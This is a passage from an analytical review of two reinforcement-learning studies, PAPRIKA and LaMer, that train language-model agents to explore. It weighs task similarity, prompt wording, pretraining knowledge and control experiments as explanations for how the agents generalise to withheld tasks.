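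The household chores share a world, so the distance between their reward functions can be computed. Suppose one function rewards putting a heated apple on the table, and another rewards putting a cooled apple there. Each gives a reward on a tiny fraction of steps, and never on the same ones, so their EPIC distance is again about 0.71. But the reward functions for a heated apple and a heated potato would be just as far apart, even though both belong to the same chore in training. Judged by this distance, heating and cooling are unrelated goals, although the agent follows the same routine of finding an object, changing its temperature and putting it down.

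That leaves descriptions, and by description many of the withheld tasks are close to something in training. PAPRIKA's groups include natural pairs:

- Twenty questions and Guess my city both ask the agent to identify a secret by asking about its properties.
- In Wordle and Mastermind, it guesses a string of symbols and learns how close the guess was.
- Battleship and Minesweeper hide objects on a grid.
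- Customer service and Murder mystery both involve interviewing people to find a cause or a culprit.

Leaving out one member of a pair keeps the other in training. Only the cellular automata and the bandit have no obvious partner.

All ten groups also share a procedure in which the agent probes, uses the reply to narrow the possibilities, and answers when few remain. The corridor sweep follows it too, since each empty cell rules out one position. A model trained on nine groups has therefore already practiced the procedure when it meets the new subject in the tenth.

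These similarities do not predict the results well. The model barely improved on Mastermind, which had a close match among the training tasks, but improved by 20 points on the bandit, which had none. A likely reason for the poor result on Mastermind is that the hard part of the game is keeping track of which of 10,000 codes are consistent with every reply so far, rather than using the template. Practice with Wordle may not teach that kind of tracking.

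The bandit departs from the template because its replies are noisy. A button that gives no reward on one press may still be the best, so pressing it again is sensible, whereas repeating a question in twenty questions is a waste. The gain on the bandit is therefore the best evidence in the study that the model learned something broader than elimination, subject to the doubts about formatting.

The prompts weaken the evidence for a *habit* in every group. The bandit instructions tell the agent to choose buttons to "collect information about their reward distribution", and the murder mystery tells it to gather enough information before deciding. LaMer's reflection prompt tells the agent to find its mistakes and make a new plan, on withheld chores as well as familiar ones. Good performance under such instructions may show that training made the model better at exploring on request, but it doesn't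 show that the model would explore when the prompt doesn't mention it.

### What the model already knew

A task withheld from fine-tuning, the extra training that researchers give to an already trained model, may still have appeared in pretraining. Bandits, Mastermind and Minesweeper are standard examples in textbooks and on the web. Pretraining may also cover facts that help with an unfamiliar chore. An agent trained only in a simulator would have to discover what a refrigerator does, whereas a language model has been trained on many descriptions of refrigerators.

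The training methods also depend on what the model can already do. PAPRIKA learns only from tasks that the untrained model sometimes solves, and the table of task groups shows that this model solved every bandit scenario and about 95% of the city, customer service and murder tasks at least once. Training made behavior the model could already produce more frequent. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) makes the same point about language agents in general, where RL mostly refines behavior that the starting model supports. If so, an improvement on a withheld group may reflect a greater tendency to use an old skill, such as asking broad questions first.

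Three kinds of control help to separate the effects of pretraining from those of learned exploration. The simplest, included in both studies, is to test the pretrained model without the extra training, which shows that pretraining alone does not produce the higher scores. In LaMer's experiments, asking this model to reflect raised its scores by only about a point on MineSweeper and Webshop and not at all on the other tasks, so the reflection prompt alone isn't the cause either. But this comparison cannot show what the extra training taught the model.

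To check whether the model merely needed more experience with long exchanges, Tajwar and colleagues trained the same Llama model on 100,000 ordinary conversations between people and GPT-4. It got worse on every task group. They suggest that such conversations reward coherence rather than information gathering, and also raise the possibility of model collapse. If the training damaged the model, the control is weak, because a damaged model would do badly whatever the reason for PAPRIKA's success. The conversations also lacked PAPRIKA's answer format. Training on a random selection of the model's own attempts would have kept the format and the games while removing the preference for quick solutions.

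The most informative control is the single-episode RL agent in LaMer's experiments. It starts from the same pretrained model as the LaMer agent and practices the same tasks with the same number of attempts, so pretrained knowledge alone cannot explain why LaMer generalizes better. The LaMer agent differs in that it trains across linked attempts and uses reflections. These differences could still interact with pretraining, since LaMer may be better at bringing out what the model already knows about kitchens.

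PAPRIKA has no such comparison, and Tajwar and colleagues expect its gains to depend on the quality of the starting model. They tested two other small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, on three of the groups, and both did worse than Llama before training. They trained neither with PAPRIKA, so it is unclear whether a model that starts with less knowledge of these games would learn to explore equally well.
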